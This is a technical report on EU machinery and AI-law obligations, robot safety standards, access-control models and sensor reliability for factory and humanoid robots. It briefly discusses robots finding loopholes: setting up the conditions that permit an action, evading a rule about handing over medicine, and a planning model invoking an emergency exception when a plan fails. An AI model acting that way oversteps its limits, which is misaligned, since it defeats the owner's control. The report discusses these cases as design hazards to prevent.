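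Official guidance has not resolved the matter. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is writing the Commission's guide to the Regulation, reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions in its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). The subgroup's leader had to write a base proposal for the others to comment on. Four chapters on other subjects were approved on 5 November, but according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the group had not fully approved the AI drafts, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. The Commission's guide will not be binding in any case. To be safe, a manufacturer can treat a frozen model as self-evolving, and it would have good reason to define the machine's task and movement space anyway.

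### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Until the summer of 2026, a robot with an AI safety component was set to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap. Parliament approved it on 16 June, and the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the Council's adoption on 29 June. The regulation came into force on 27 July.

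The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, the aim was to reorganize the obligations, and the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

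Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* stresses that the Machinery Regulation's own starting date did not move. The Regulation may therefore lack its detailed AI requirements for about the first eighteen months that it applies. In the meantime, manufacturers can use recognized standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which partly determines which AI systems the new requirements will cover. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A model that checks the solvent store for people so that the robot doesn't hit them would meet this definition, but one that only decides whether the robot may film in the break room would not.

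### Which standard covers which machine

The Regulation sets objectives, and manufacturers mostly use standards for the engineering details. ISO 10218 covers the robot's arms, but which standard covers the rest of the machine depends on how it moves and where it works.

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots, including wheeled bases with arms | Published American standard |
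| ISO 26058-1 | Industrial mobile robots other than trucks and self-balancing robots | Working draft |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance | Committee draft |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots outside industry, such as in homes | Published |

R15.08 best fits a factory robot with a wide, stable base. A robot that is essentially a driverless truck, or that has to balance on two wheels, would need a different standard. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* would give stable robots the international standard they lack, but it was only a working draft in June 2026. ISO's draft for balancing robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was slightly further along, at stage 30.20, when the committee consults its members on a draft. This draft covers the robots themselves, and ISO plans a second part on installing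 them in a workplace.

Both drafts exclude potentially explosive environments, as ISO 10218-2 does, so a manufacturer could follow all three and still have no guidance from them on using a robot in a solvent store full of vapour.

Balancing robots need their own standard because cutting the power, one of the oldest safety measures in industry, may make them fall. A conventional arm with brakes stays roughly where it is when the power goes off, but a two-legged robot, or one balancing on two wheels, needs its motors to stay upright.

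A robot that falls after stopping can hit people who would have been safe if it had stayed upright. A balancing robot 1.7 metres tall could stop within the 1.16 metres calculated earlier and then topple onto someone 1.5 metres away. If it fell like a rigid, uniform pole, its top would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second. This is only a rough guide, because a real robot would partly fold at the joints, but it is far faster than any engineer would let a robot arm approach a person.

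Under the Machinery Regulation's general rules, a machine should cut the energy to its motors after a normal stop, but it may keep them powered where operation requires this, as long as it monitors the stop. Losing power must not create a hazard, the machine must be stable enough not to fall, and an emergency stop must not add new risks. These rules seem to mean that a balancing robot must either reach a stable posture before the power goes off or have a mechanical way to stay up.

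### China's humanoid standards

Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that China has published its first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, covering an overall framework, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, and physical tasks. The sixth specifies a simulation platform on which different companies' robots can take the same tests. The article includes an interview with E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the centre that led the drafting of the motion-control standard.

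The recommended maximum speed near people is 0.5 metres per second, about half an adult's strolling pace. The newspaper calls this a safety red line, which is a strong term for a recommendation. The rule is simpler than ISO's separation formula, which allows 0.5 metres per second when a person is about 0.76 metres away, given the braking and sensing figures used earlier. The Chinese figure is stricter than the formula at larger distances, but would allow far more speed at 0.5 metres.

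Most of the other reported numbers concern whether the robot can do its job. It should walk stably at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground without a load. With one arm, it should pick up rigid objects at least 90 percent of the time and soft or fragile objects at least 85 percent of the time. The planning standard requires at least 95 percent accuracy in extracting and combining information. E describes these figures as a floor, and they seem reasonable as minimums for competence. A presence condition would need a much stricter test, because a robot that wrongly judged that nobody was in the solvent store one time in twenty would be a serious danger.

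A draft from China's industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026). The standards would cover safety governance and a system of unique identifiers for robots. An identifier could help an access-control system establish which robot is trying to enter a room, but the room's owner would still have to decide whether to let it in.

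### The four rules under European law

European law requires the substance of the aisle rule. The robot must detect people in the aisle and be able to slow down and stop safely under all the conditions its maker allows for. The Machinery Regulation doesn't specify a speed, so the speed comes from standards and the risk assessment. The law also allows driving "at any hour", but if the robot needs a supervisory function, that function must be active at night as well as during the day.

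The law doesn't require the solvent-store rule's hours of 22:00 to 06:00, though the owner is free to impose them. The law requires protection for anyone inside, but it would allow a robot that detects people and keeps clear of them, so the owner's condition that nobody be inside is stricter than the law. The law may be stricter than the owner's rule on vapour. A robot that works in a potentially explosive atmosphere must meet separate EU rules on explosion protection. If it doesn't, it may not enter such an atmosphere even at 23:00 with nobody inside.

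The law permits but does not require the parts-cage rule, under which a named supervisor must stand beside the cage when a robot opens it. The clause on categories of operator could help the factory restrict who may order the cage open, but a category such as "supervisors" is broader than one named person, and restricting who gives the order does not ensure that person is at the door. The remote supervisor defined in the Regulation could meet every legal duty from another building without satisfying the owner's rule. If the named supervisor stands at the cage, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to protect that person from the moving arms like anyone else.

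The Machinery Regulation doesn't cover the break-room rule, because filming people doesn't injure them. EU data protection law covers recordings of identifiable workers, and the Omnibus leaves that law in place. The duty to record safety decisions could conflict with the owner's rule if a robot detects people by camera and its maker logs the footage. The Regulation requires data on the decision and doesn't mention video, so the maker could record that the robot detected a person at 14:03 and slowed down, then discard the images.

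## Writing the permissions down so that a machine can check them

The factory owner wrote the four rules for people, who will mostly agree on what "near" and "beside" mean. A computer needs distances, mapped zones and a fixed format for the rules, so that the same facts always give the same answer. Access-control researchers have been designing such formats for decades, usually to control who can open files. Their later models added kinds of conditions that rules based only on job roles could not express.

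### From job titles to who else is in the room

*Role-based access control* attaches permissions to jobs instead of individuals. Formally, one list, UA ⊆ U × R, pairs users with the roles they may take on, and another, PA ⊆ P × R, pairs permissions with roles. A user who has activated role *r* may use permission *p* if (*p*, *r*) is in PA. The factory could create a "fetcher" role that may open the parts cage, and assign that role to the robot but not to the floor-cleaning machine. It couldn't add "only while the supervisor is there", because a role carries the same permissions in every situation.

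Covington, Long and colleagues (2001), in *Securing Context-Aware Applications Using Environment Roles*, addressed this for the Aware Home, a house full of sensors at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They kept the roles for people and added roles for the state of the surroundings, such as "weekdays" or "in kitchen". The list of permissions becomes PA ⊆ P × R × 2^ER, where ER is the set of environment roles. Each entry names a permission, a user role and a set of environment roles, and the system grants a request only if the user role and all the environment roles in the entry are active. One entry can let children use the intercom on weekdays while they are in the kitchen.

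The solvent-store rule would need two environment roles, "night hours" and "store empty". Covington and colleagues define business hours as 08:00 < time < 17:00, but defining night hours the same way, as 22:00 < time < 06:00, would fail because no time of day is both after 22:00 and before 06:00. The owner has to write "after 22:00 or before 06:00" instead. "Store empty" is harder to manage because it has to end as soon as a sensor detects a person, which can happen at any moment, whereas a role based on the clock can have an expiry time. The formal test applies only at the moment of the request.

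Other researchers worked on time and place separately. *TRBAC*, by Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, switches whole roles on and off at set times, with exceptions for particular users. A "night fetcher" role could run from 22:00 to 06:00. Joshi, Bertino and colleagues extended this in GTRBAC, which can also limit when a role carries a particular permission. The robot could then stay a fetcher all day and lose only its access to the solvent store at 06:00.

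*GEO-RBAC*, by Damiani, Bertino and colleagues, ties permissions to place by giving each role a boundary on a map. The system converts a user's coordinates into a named place, and the role works only inside its boundary. A doctor, for example, might be able to request a patient's record only while in the doctor's own department. The aisle rule could be written this way, with a "driver in the aisle" role. The solvent store is a poor fit because the robot needs permission to enter while it is still outside, so the owner would have to tie that permission to the patch of aisle outside the door.

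*A Spatio-Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model*, by Ray and Toahchoodee, gets round this by limiting the user's location, the object's location and the time separately. In their example, a bank teller may read a confidential file only from inside the bank, during working hours, while the file is in the secure room. Similarly, the robot could have permission to open the store's door from the aisle at night. The model does not refer to anybody else who might be in the store.

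Yet other people are often the reason for the rule. When a task needs two people so that neither can cheat, *A formal proximity model for RBAC systems* points out, it matters more that they are in the same room than which room it is. *Prox-RBAC* can count people in a place, and its notation comes close to the owner's own words:

```
while (at_most 0 person in SolventStore) timeout 0
while (at_least 1 cage_supervisor in CageFront) timeout 0
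```

The word `while` makes the system repeat the check for as long as the action lasts, whereas `when` would make it check only at the start. The timeout is how long the permission lasts after the condition fails. An employee reading accounts under supervision might keep the file open for a few minutes during a shift change, but a robot with its hand on the cage door should probably lose permission immediately.

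The second line has a problem, though, because a place in *Prox-RBAC* must have physical barriers and controlled entrances. The system tracks people by recording who passes through those entrances. The solvent store could qualify, but the floor in front of the cage has no walls. The language also has no clock, so rules written in it can't include the store's hours.

*Attribute-based access control* removes the need to squeeze every condition into a role. For a subject *s*, action *a*, object *o* and surroundings *e*:

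permit(*s*, *a*, *o*, *e*) = true if the attributes of *s*, *a*, *o* and *e* meet the rule's conditions

The subject's role is just one more attribute. All four of the owner's rules fit this form, including the solvent-store rule, which combines time, room and people. The drawback is that a manager can no longer tell what the robot may do from its role alone, because the answer depends on the values of all the attributes at that moment.

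A conventional attribute check happens when the request arrives. *Usage control*, which Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, set out, continues the checks during the action. *Prox-RBAC* borrows its semantics for `while`. In simplified notation:

allowed(*s*, *o*, *a*) ⇒ the starting conditions hold

stopped(*s*, *o*, *a*) ⇐ an ongoing condition no longer holds

Usage control also adds obligations, which are actions someone must take in connection with the access, and attributes that change through use. The owner could require the robot to shut the cage afterwards, or could count the cans it takes each night and stop it after three. Park and Sandhu left delegation for later work, so their model doesn't cover what happens when the robot passes part of a job to another machine.

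### The four rules in a form a machine can check

The table below combines attribute rules with the ongoing checks of usage control. Each rule applies only while the robot is in the zone listed. The distances and speeds are assumptions, and the owner would have to decide on the actual values. The certified safety functions could always slow the robot further.

| Rule | Subject | Action | Object | Zone | Time window | Presence condition | Required approval |
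|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle, slow: permit | Robot | Drive at up to 0.5 m/s | Aisle floor | Aisle | Any | None | None |
| Aisle, fast: permit | Robot | Drive at up to 1.0 m/s | Aisle floor | Aisle | Any | Nobody within 3 m, throughout | None |
| Solvent store: permit | Robot | Enter and remain | Solvent store | Aisle at the store door, then the store | 22:00–06:00 | Nobody in the store, throughout | None |
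| Parts cage: permit | Robot | Open | Cage door | Aisle at the cage | Any | Named supervisor in the marked area beside the cage, throughout | None |
| Break room: deny | Robot | Record video | Camera feed | Break room | Any | At least one person in the room | None |

The aisle rule has two lines so that a robot can still drive when its sensors can't establish whether anyone is near. One line always permits it to drive slowly, and the other permits it to speed up only once it has established that the way is clear. If the slow line applied only when somebody was near, a robot with uncertain readings would have no permission to drive at all.

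The approval column is empty in every row, which may surprise the owner. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines an approval as an explicit confirmation from a user or a designated reviewer. The cage rule requires the supervisor's presence but not their confirmation, so it would be satisfied even if the supervisor had come over to object.

### When two rules clash, or none applies

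Suppose the maintenance team adds a rule that permits the robot to record video in any zone, at any hour, to diagnose navigation faults. At 14:03 the robot gets stuck between two chairs in the break room while three people are having lunch. The maintenance rule applies, since it covers every zone and hour, and it permits recording. The break-room rule also applies, because people are in the room, and it denies recording.

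Under *deny overrides*, a common way of combining rules, one applicable denial overrides any number of permissions, so the robot may not record. Under *permit overrides*, it would film the lunch. If the system used the first applicable rule, the result would depend on the order of the rules. Here, *deny overrides* gives the owner what they want, and the maintenance team gets only wheel and position data. Software can also search a rule set for clashes like this before anyone installs it.

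*Default denial* means that the robot may do only what some rule permits. Applied strictly to the table, it makes the robot nearly useless. The robot may enter the solvent store, but no rule lets it pick up a can. No rule lets it drive into the break room either, although the recording rule makes sense only if it sometimes goes there. At 06:00 a robot still in the store loses its permission to remain, and no rule permits it to drive out. The owner has to add these ordinary permissions, including one to leave a zone even after the permission to be there has ended. The alternative, allowing whatever the owner hasn't forbidden, would let the robot drive out into the car park because no rule mentions it.

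Default denial also helps when facts are missing, provided the system grants permissions only on established facts. If a camera is blocked, the system can't establish that the store is empty or that the supervisor is at the cage, so the robot may not enter the store or open the cage. Rules written as permissions therefore don't need a default assumption about who is present, which is useful because no single assumption is cautious in every zone.

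The break-room rule is a prohibition, so treating an unknown condition as "not met" can allow an action instead of blocking it. Suppose the lights are off and the robot can't tell whether someone is asleep on the sofa. If the system treats the condition that a person is present as not met, it skips the denial, and the maintenance permission lets the robot record. It would be better to rewrite the rule as a permission to record in the break room only when the room is known to be empty, and to exclude that room from the maintenance rule. This also removes the clash between the two rules.

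### Who may give the robot orders

So far the rules have covered what the robot may do, whoever asked. Bayreuther, Jacob and colleagues (2022), in *BlueSky*, consider humanoid robots in an assisted-living home, where residents, relatives, care workers and doctors may all give orders. They argue that the system must check the person asking as well as the robot. If a resident sends the robot for a pain reliever and either of them lacks the right to access medicine, the robot should refuse. For a job made up of steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, requested by a person *S* and carried out by a robot *R*, every step has to pass:

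allowed((*S*, *R*), *T*) ⇒ allowed((*S*, *R*), *T*₁) ∧ … ∧ allowed((*S*, *R*), *T*ₙ)

Without the check on the person, a temporary worker who isn't allowed to have solvents could send the robot for some. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with more rights than its user uses those rights on the user's behalf. But requiring that the worker be allowed to carry out every step personally would be too strict. The owner may bar all staff from the solvent store at night and send the robot so that nobody has to breathe the vapour. A sensible check would require the worker to have the right to receive the solvent and the robot to have the right to fetch it.

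Zhou and Zhang call the authority that a person hands over for one task a *grant*. It is part of the person's own authority, and the organization's rules limit it further. Wei and Xiong give a formal condition for passing a grant on without enlarging it. Let C be the effects a grant permits, O its obligations, X its limits on which sources may fill in details of the task, and Δ its conditions of validity, such as a deadline. The new grant, marked with a prime, must satisfy:

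C′ ⊆ C, O ⊆ O′, X ⊆ X′ and Δ′ ⇒ Δ

When one machine passes a grant to another, the new grant can't allow more than the original. It may permit fewer effects, add duties and constraints, or expire sooner. Since every handover follows this rule, the last machine in a chain can't have more authority than the first. For example, a robot might have a grant to fetch one can from the store and deliver it to bench 4 by 23:30. It could let a transport cart carry the can along the aisle by the same deadline, but it couldn't extend the cart's deadline to midnight.

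Limits on quantity need extra care. If the robot asks two carts to bring one can each, each cart obeys its limit but the worker ends up with two cans. Wei and Xiong propose a shared ledger in which a machine reserves the can before fetching it, so the second reservation fails. They also cite cA2A, a system for software agents whose technical report describes narrowing checks on 5,400 generated delegation chains, at about 0.22 milliseconds per link. That suggests the check is fast enough for a robot, although machines on the factory floor must also be able to reach the ledger.

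Text that the robot reads can't add to a grant, just as the hospital notice couldn't change a signed order. Wei and Xiong separate plain data from *evidence*, which may settle a choice that the grant left open, and from authority, which may change the grant. The source of the information determines its category, regardless of any claim in the text about its own status. A staff directory might count as evidence of which bench the worker uses.

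### Breaking the glass

A *break-glass* rule, named after the pane over a fire alarm, permits an exception to the usual permissions and ensures that somebody reviews it afterwards. It could apply when a production line stops at 03:00, the spare part is in the cage, and the named supervisor has gone home ill. Hospitals use such rules to let a doctor open the record of a patient in someone else's care.

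The owner could add a permission to open the cage for 15 minutes after the shift lead approves it and gives a reason, as long as the shift lead stands in the marked area throughout. This would be the first rule on the floor to use the approval column. It would also carry obligations to log the order with its reason and to notify the owner immediately.

This works under deny overrides because the original cage rule is a permission. When the supervisor is away, that rule doesn't apply, so it produces no denial to override the emergency permission. If the owner had written "deny unless the supervisor is there", the denial would override the emergency permission, and the owner would have to write the exception into the prohibition. The exception should cover only the owner's rules, not the safety limits. The robot's planning model should have no way to invoke it, because otherwise the model could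 do so whenever a plan failed for lack of permission.

Covington and colleagues let the surroundings trigger an exception. If the Aware Home detects that a resident has fallen, it generates a request for medical help and approves it automatically. Suppose somebody collapses in the solvent store at 23:00. The owner's rule keeps the robot out because a person is inside. An automatic exception that lets the robot call for help is easy to defend, because the robot doesn't have to move. Letting it drive in automatically is harder to defend, because it would have to distinguish a collapsed worker from one kneeling to read a label.

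### Recent designs for robots and agents

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) proposes a framework called CoRVE for recording the consent of people affected by a robot's actions. Each record has six fields, ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩: the person consenting, the actions allowed, the places, the start and end times, any actions the person has ruled out, and whether the robot may pass the consent on. The last field is "no" by default.

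The record works for a worker who agrees to let the robot film a faulty coffee machine from 14:00 to 14:10. It holds only that worker's consent, so it doesn't cover the other people in the break room, and the worker can't waive the owner's rule. The record also has no field for who else must be present, which the cage rule requires.

CoRVE also computes a risk score from how irreversible an action is, the age of the consent, the length of the chain of robots and the vagueness of the original wording. In Haklidir's example, a bedside robot three robots down the chain is about to give oral medicine, three hours after the patient agreed to "daily care assistance". Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4 and contributes 0.24 to the score. The other three factors each have a weight of 0.2, and the consent's age contributes 0.075, the length of the chain 0.12 and the vague wording 0.06. The total of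 0.495 exceeds the threshold of 0.45, so the system asks the patient again. With these weights, a consent that has reached its maximum age adds only 0.2, so age alone would never trigger a new request, and the end time in the record has to do so instead. Haklidir describes the notation as conceptual, with no implementation or calibrated weights, and CoRVE doesn't yet model a person withdrawing consent.

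A factory may also install skills from different suppliers. *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each software module come with a machine-readable contract. The permission part lists the zones the module needs to enter, how close it comes to people, the forces it uses, the data it reads and any duty to keep an audit log. The system compares this list with the site's rules before installing the module. For example, if the site allowed only driving in corridors, the system would reject a module that needed to work within half a metre of people to hand them objects. The system also checks permissions when the module runs, which is necessary for a permission that changes at 22:00.

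Qin and colleagues tested their contracts on faults that other people had documented in robot software. The checker predicted 10 of 32 integration failures in one collection and 10 of 16 in another, and raised no false alarms on the control cases. However, neither collection contained an integration failure caused by permissions, so these results are not evidence for or against the permissions part of the contract, which Qin and colleagues call forward-looking.

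Bayreuther and colleagues build the rules into the robot's task planning. They draw on *activity-centric access control*, in which permission for one activity can depend on the state of others, so that a robot may load a dishwasher only if it is already open. One of their rules closely resembles the owner's cage rule. A robot may enter a private room only if

enter ∈ affordances(room) ∧ is_resident(source, room) ∧ is_inside(resident(room), room)

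The three conditions are that the robot can physically enter, that the person asking lives there, and that the resident is inside. Bayreuther and colleagues found such rules cumbersome when an action involved many objects, and they left open how often the robot should recheck them. In their first implementation on a real robot, ARMAR-III refused to bring medicine to a user without the necessary permissions. This shows the parts can work together, but it doesn't measure how often they fail.

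The same work identifies two loopholes. The first is that a robot forbidden to hand pain relievers to a certain person could put the box on a nearby table, where the person can pick it up. The remedy is a rule about the outcome, which forbids the robot to bring the medicine within that person's reach. The second loophole is that a robot may be able to create the conditions under which it is permitted to act. On the factory floor, it could ask the colleague in the solvent store to step outside so that it may enter. The rule as written allows this, which the owner may or may not want.

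Wei and Xiong base their whole model, AGAC, on outcomes. A grant lists permitted *effects*, and each tool has a signed *effect contract* that lists everything a given call could cause. The system allows a call *c* only if κ(*c*) ⊆ C, where κ(*c*) is the set of effects the contract lists for that call and C is the set the grant permits. If the contract is missing, the system refuses the call.

Suppose at 21:50 the robot parks outside the solvent store, opens the door and reaches in for a can. A rule against the command "drive into the store" would not apply, but a rule about the effect "part of the robot is inside the store" would, provided the contract for the reaching movement lists that effect.

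This is difficult with a vision-language-action model. A tool that sends an email to a named address has a short list of effects, but a model told to "pick up the can" might move the arm almost anywhere. An accurate contract would list so many effects that the system would refuse every call, and a shorter one might leave out effects that occur. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that their guarantees depend on accurate contracts, which their model can't ensure. They prove their results from stated assumptions and haven't measured the system in operation.

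The designs also disagree about what can be undone. Haklidir counts opening a door as fully reversible, but this overlooks the components that might disappear from the parts cage while its door is open. Wei and Xiong list physical actuation among the irreversible effects, which need fresh human approval. If that covered every movement, the shift lead would have to approve each turn of the wheels. The owner would have to classify each of the robot's actions as reversible or irreversible.

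### What people leave unsaid

The main objection to all these models is that people can't write down everything they mean. Zhou and Zhang connect this to an older problem in software engineering, that people find it hard to say what they want a system to do until they see it working. Nobody wrote down that the robot must not film the break room through the open door from the aisle, or block the fire exit while it waits for 22:00, though a new employee would know both without being told.

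Default denial only partly solves the problem of missing rules. If the owner forgot to mention some kind of action, the robot won't take it, and the worst result is usually a job left undone. But default denial doesn't stop the robot from misusing a permission it does have. For example, if the robot is allowed to drive in an aisle and no rule limits where it can stop, it could block a fire exit that opens off the aisle.

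Several systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey derive narrower rules from the task. Conseca does this from context that the designers have marked as trusted, and DRIFT works out which steps and values a task should involve and can revise them as it goes. A robot sent to fetch one can of thinner would then have far less authority than its full list of permissions gives it. These rules are only as good as the system's translation of the request, and an action can be relevant to the task without being permitted, such as entering the solvent store at 21:50 to fetch the thinner.

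Other systems use a user's earlier choices to predict what they would allow. This may work for routine matters, such as which bench to deliver to, but predicting that the supervisor would agree is a poor substitute for having the supervisor present at the cage.

The robot can also ask for permission. Janus, another system in the survey, applies fixed rules first and passes the calls they don't approve to an assistant that can consult the user. Haklidir warns that people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading. Wei and Xiong recommend that a request state the consequence and offer a less intrusive alternative. For example, instead of "May I enter the solvent store?", it is better to ask "The store is closed until 22:00. Shall I take the can from the trolley in the aisle?"

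On a floor with a few zones, an owner could probably start with a short set of rules and add one whenever the robot keeps asking the same question. This won't stop the robot from blocking the fire exit, because it already has permission to be in the aisle and has no reason to ask. Somebody has to notice the robot standing there and write the missing rule.

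## Establishing where the robot is, what time it is and who is there

At 22:30 the factory robot checks whether it may enter the solvent store. The rule allows entry at this hour if the room is empty, and the room's camera detects nobody, so the software permits entry. But a worker in a respirator is crouching behind the drums. The owner wrote the rule correctly and the software applied it correctly, but the robot enters an occupied room because the software had wrong information about who was there.

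### Where the robot is

The simplest way for a wheeled robot to track its position is to measure how far its wheels have turned, but small errors accumulate. *Deployment-Ready UWB Localization for Industrial Ground Robots with Automatic Anchor Calibration* (2026) reports that this method alone drifted by up to 13.9 metres on an experimental forklift, enough to place the robot in the wrong room. Robots therefore also measure their position against something fixed. Many compare laser scans of the walls with a stored map, and some measure their distance to radio anchors around the building.

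The same work tested radio positioning on a commercial warehouse vehicle. Indoors, the largest error fell from 0.74 metres to 0.13 metres once the calculation allowed for distortions in the radio distances and uncertainty about the anchors' positions. On the experimental forklift, the improved method had an average error of 0.13 metres but a largest error of 1.06 metres. For a forbidden zone, the largest error matters more than the average, because an error of a metre can put the robot on the wrong side of a doorway.

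Positioning software also estimates its own error, but the estimate is often far too low. Before the improvement, the warehouse vehicle's errors were typically about 25 times what the software estimated. In *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested laser-based systems by computing the region that should contain the robot 99.73 percent of the time. On recordings from a wheeled robot, one system's regions contained it less than 0.1 percent of the time. For the best existing system, the figure was about 85 percent.

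Their own method assumes only that each sensor's error stays below a fixed limit, and computes a region that must then contain the robot. The region contained the robot throughout their tests, but the guarantee fails if a sensor's error exceeds its limit. One recording came from a long corridor like the factory's aisle. A laser scanner detects much the same walls all the way along, so it can't easily measure how far the robot has moved. Without the part of the method that handles this problem, the region never contained the robot's true position in that recording. The solvent store is at the far end of the aisle, so an error along the aisle would do the most harm.

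The owner can allow for position error by keeping the robot's centre a set distance from a forbidden zone:

margin = position error + body radius + distance travelled during the delay + stopping distance

margin = 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.80 m

These figures apply to a robot that moves at 1.0 metre per second and takes 0.1 seconds to react. If the software places the robot's centre 0.80 metres from the store's threshold when it orders a stop, the true distance may be only 0.65 metres. In that case, the robot travels 0.10 metres before the brakes act and 0.15 metres while braking, so its centre stops 0.40 metres from the threshold, with the front of its body at the threshold.

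At 0.25 metres per second, the margin shrinks to about 0.59 metres, using the braking figures from the separation formula. At full speed with a position error of 0.74 metres, it grows to 1.39 metres. The body radius assumes folded arms, so the margin must be larger when an arm is outstretched. Margins also use up floor space, so the robot needs a passage at least 1.60 metres wide between two forbidden zones.

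To decide when a position is too uncertain to use, aviation engineers set an *alert limit*, the largest position error they can accept. They compare it with a *protection level*, which *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) describes as a margin that keeps the risk from rare, large errors acceptably low. On the factory floor, the alert limit would be 0.15 metres. If the protection level rose above that, the 0.80-metre margin would no longer be enough, and the robot should keep further away or stop.

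A position reading also goes out of date quickly. If a robot is moving at 1.0 metre per second, a reading that is half a second old is wrong by half a metre. The robot in *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) brakes if its measured position or heading jumps abnormally, or if position data stop arriving for longer than a set time. After braking, it doesn't resume automatically. *Information Control Barrier Functions* (2024) proposes steering a robot away from situations in which it could lose track of its position, before that happens.

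### What time it is

Time is the easiest of the three facts to establish, but clocks can be wrong. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, or ten minutes over a year if nothing corrects it. Most computers correct the drift by checking a time server. The owner can allow for any remaining error by shortening the permitted hours. If the clock could be a minute out, a robot permitted to use the solvent store from 22:00 to 06:00 should use it only from 22:01 to 05:59.

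Time zones can cause larger errors. If the factory in Germany runs its software on Coordinated Universal Time, the robot could enter the store until 07:00 local time in winter, instead of 06:00. Software set to local time can produce the same error on the night in March when the clocks go forward, if it calculates the end of the period by adding eight hours to 22:00.

The software also relies on clocks to put events in order. Suppose the camera's clock is three seconds ahead of the door sensor's. The camera records an empty room, and two seconds later a worker walks in. The timestamps place the door opening one second before the image of the empty room, so the software infers that the worker has left.

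### Who is there

No common sensor establishes everything the presence conditions need.

| Sensor | What it establishes | How it can be wrong | How long the reading lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner | An object is in the scanned area | Misses people outside the scanned plane or behind objects | A fraction of a second |
| Camera with learned detection | Something in view looks like a person | Misses people who are hidden, in unusual poses or in unusual clothing | A fraction of a second |
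| Badge reader | A particular badge is nearby | Misses people without badges and accepts borrowed ones | Until the wearer could have walked away |
| Door sensor | The door has opened, or someone has passed through | Can count two people as one | While the door stays shut, if the count was right |

A laser scanner reacts to any solid object, so it doesn't have to be trained to recognise people. However, the usual type scans only a flat plane and can miss someone leaning over it. Newer safety-rated sensors cover a volume. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes a depth camera, made by the German manufacturer Sick, that is rated at performance level (PL) c. In Motion and Mechatronics' *Robot Safety is Now 3D*, Sonair announces a certified ultrasonic sensor small enough to build into a humanoid's body. Neither type can detect a person hidden behind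 a stack of drums.

Cameras on the building can cover places the robot can't see. NVIDIA's *Robot Safety*, a product page, describes a design in which these cameras watch the inside of a trailer while a driverless forklift loads it. The forklift works at full speed while no workers are in the monitored area. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept. A similar camera could check the solvent store before the robot opens the door.

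Badges can identify the supervisor, but a badge reader would also register the supervisor as present if the badge were on a jacket hanging beside the cage. Tracking badges by radio adds position error, and an error of 0.74 metres is too large to establish that somebody is standing inside a marked area one metre across.

People can make a presence reading out of date almost immediately. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, someone two metres from the solvent store's door could be inside in 1.25 seconds. A door sensor can keep a camera reading valid for longer, because a room that was empty is still empty if the door has stayed shut since. This works only if the first reading was right. A door counter that misses someone entering will keep showing an empty room until somebody corrects it.

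An authentic sensor reading can also be old or wrong. Haas, Ulz and Steger, in *Secured Action Authorization for Industrial Mobile Robots*, propose that sensors sign their readings so that an attacker on the robot's network can't alter them unnoticed. Once the readings confirm the robot's location and its distance from a machine, a secure chip issues a one-time ticket for the action. The ticket depends on a counter, which prevents an attacker from reusing it, but the counter doesn't measure the age of the reading, so the system would need a separate time limit to reject old readings. Signing also doesn't correct a wrong reading, such as when a camera misses a person standing behind drums.

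### Learned detection in safety functions

Camera software trained to recognize people can also tell them from carts. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of this kind in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. The detector, meant to stop a robot arm when people come near, missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled appearances of people in 2,520 images, or about 25 percent. The researchers had deliberately included difficult images, so the miss rate in ordinary use might be much lower.

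The misses had three main causes: people hidden behind objects, unusual poses such as bending to tie a shoe, and unexpected clothing such as a fire-protection suit. All three could apply to the worker in the solvent store. The researchers added more camera angles and conventional motion detection. Motion detection would help with a worker moving in a protective suit, but not with someone who has collapsed and is lying still.

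Kurzidem and colleagues also calculate that if the system combined nine consecutive images, the chance of missing a person in all nine would be 0.2518⁹, or about four in a million. They compare this with the limit for PL b, which is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. But that chance is per encounter, not per hour. If ten people an hour came within the arm's reach, the system would miss someone about once in 25,000 hours, which is too often for PL b.

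The larger problem is that the calculation requires misses to be independent of one another, as Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge. At 30 images per second, nine images take 0.3 seconds. A person tying a shoe will be in nearly the same pose in all nine, so a detector that misses the person in the first image will probably miss them in the rest.

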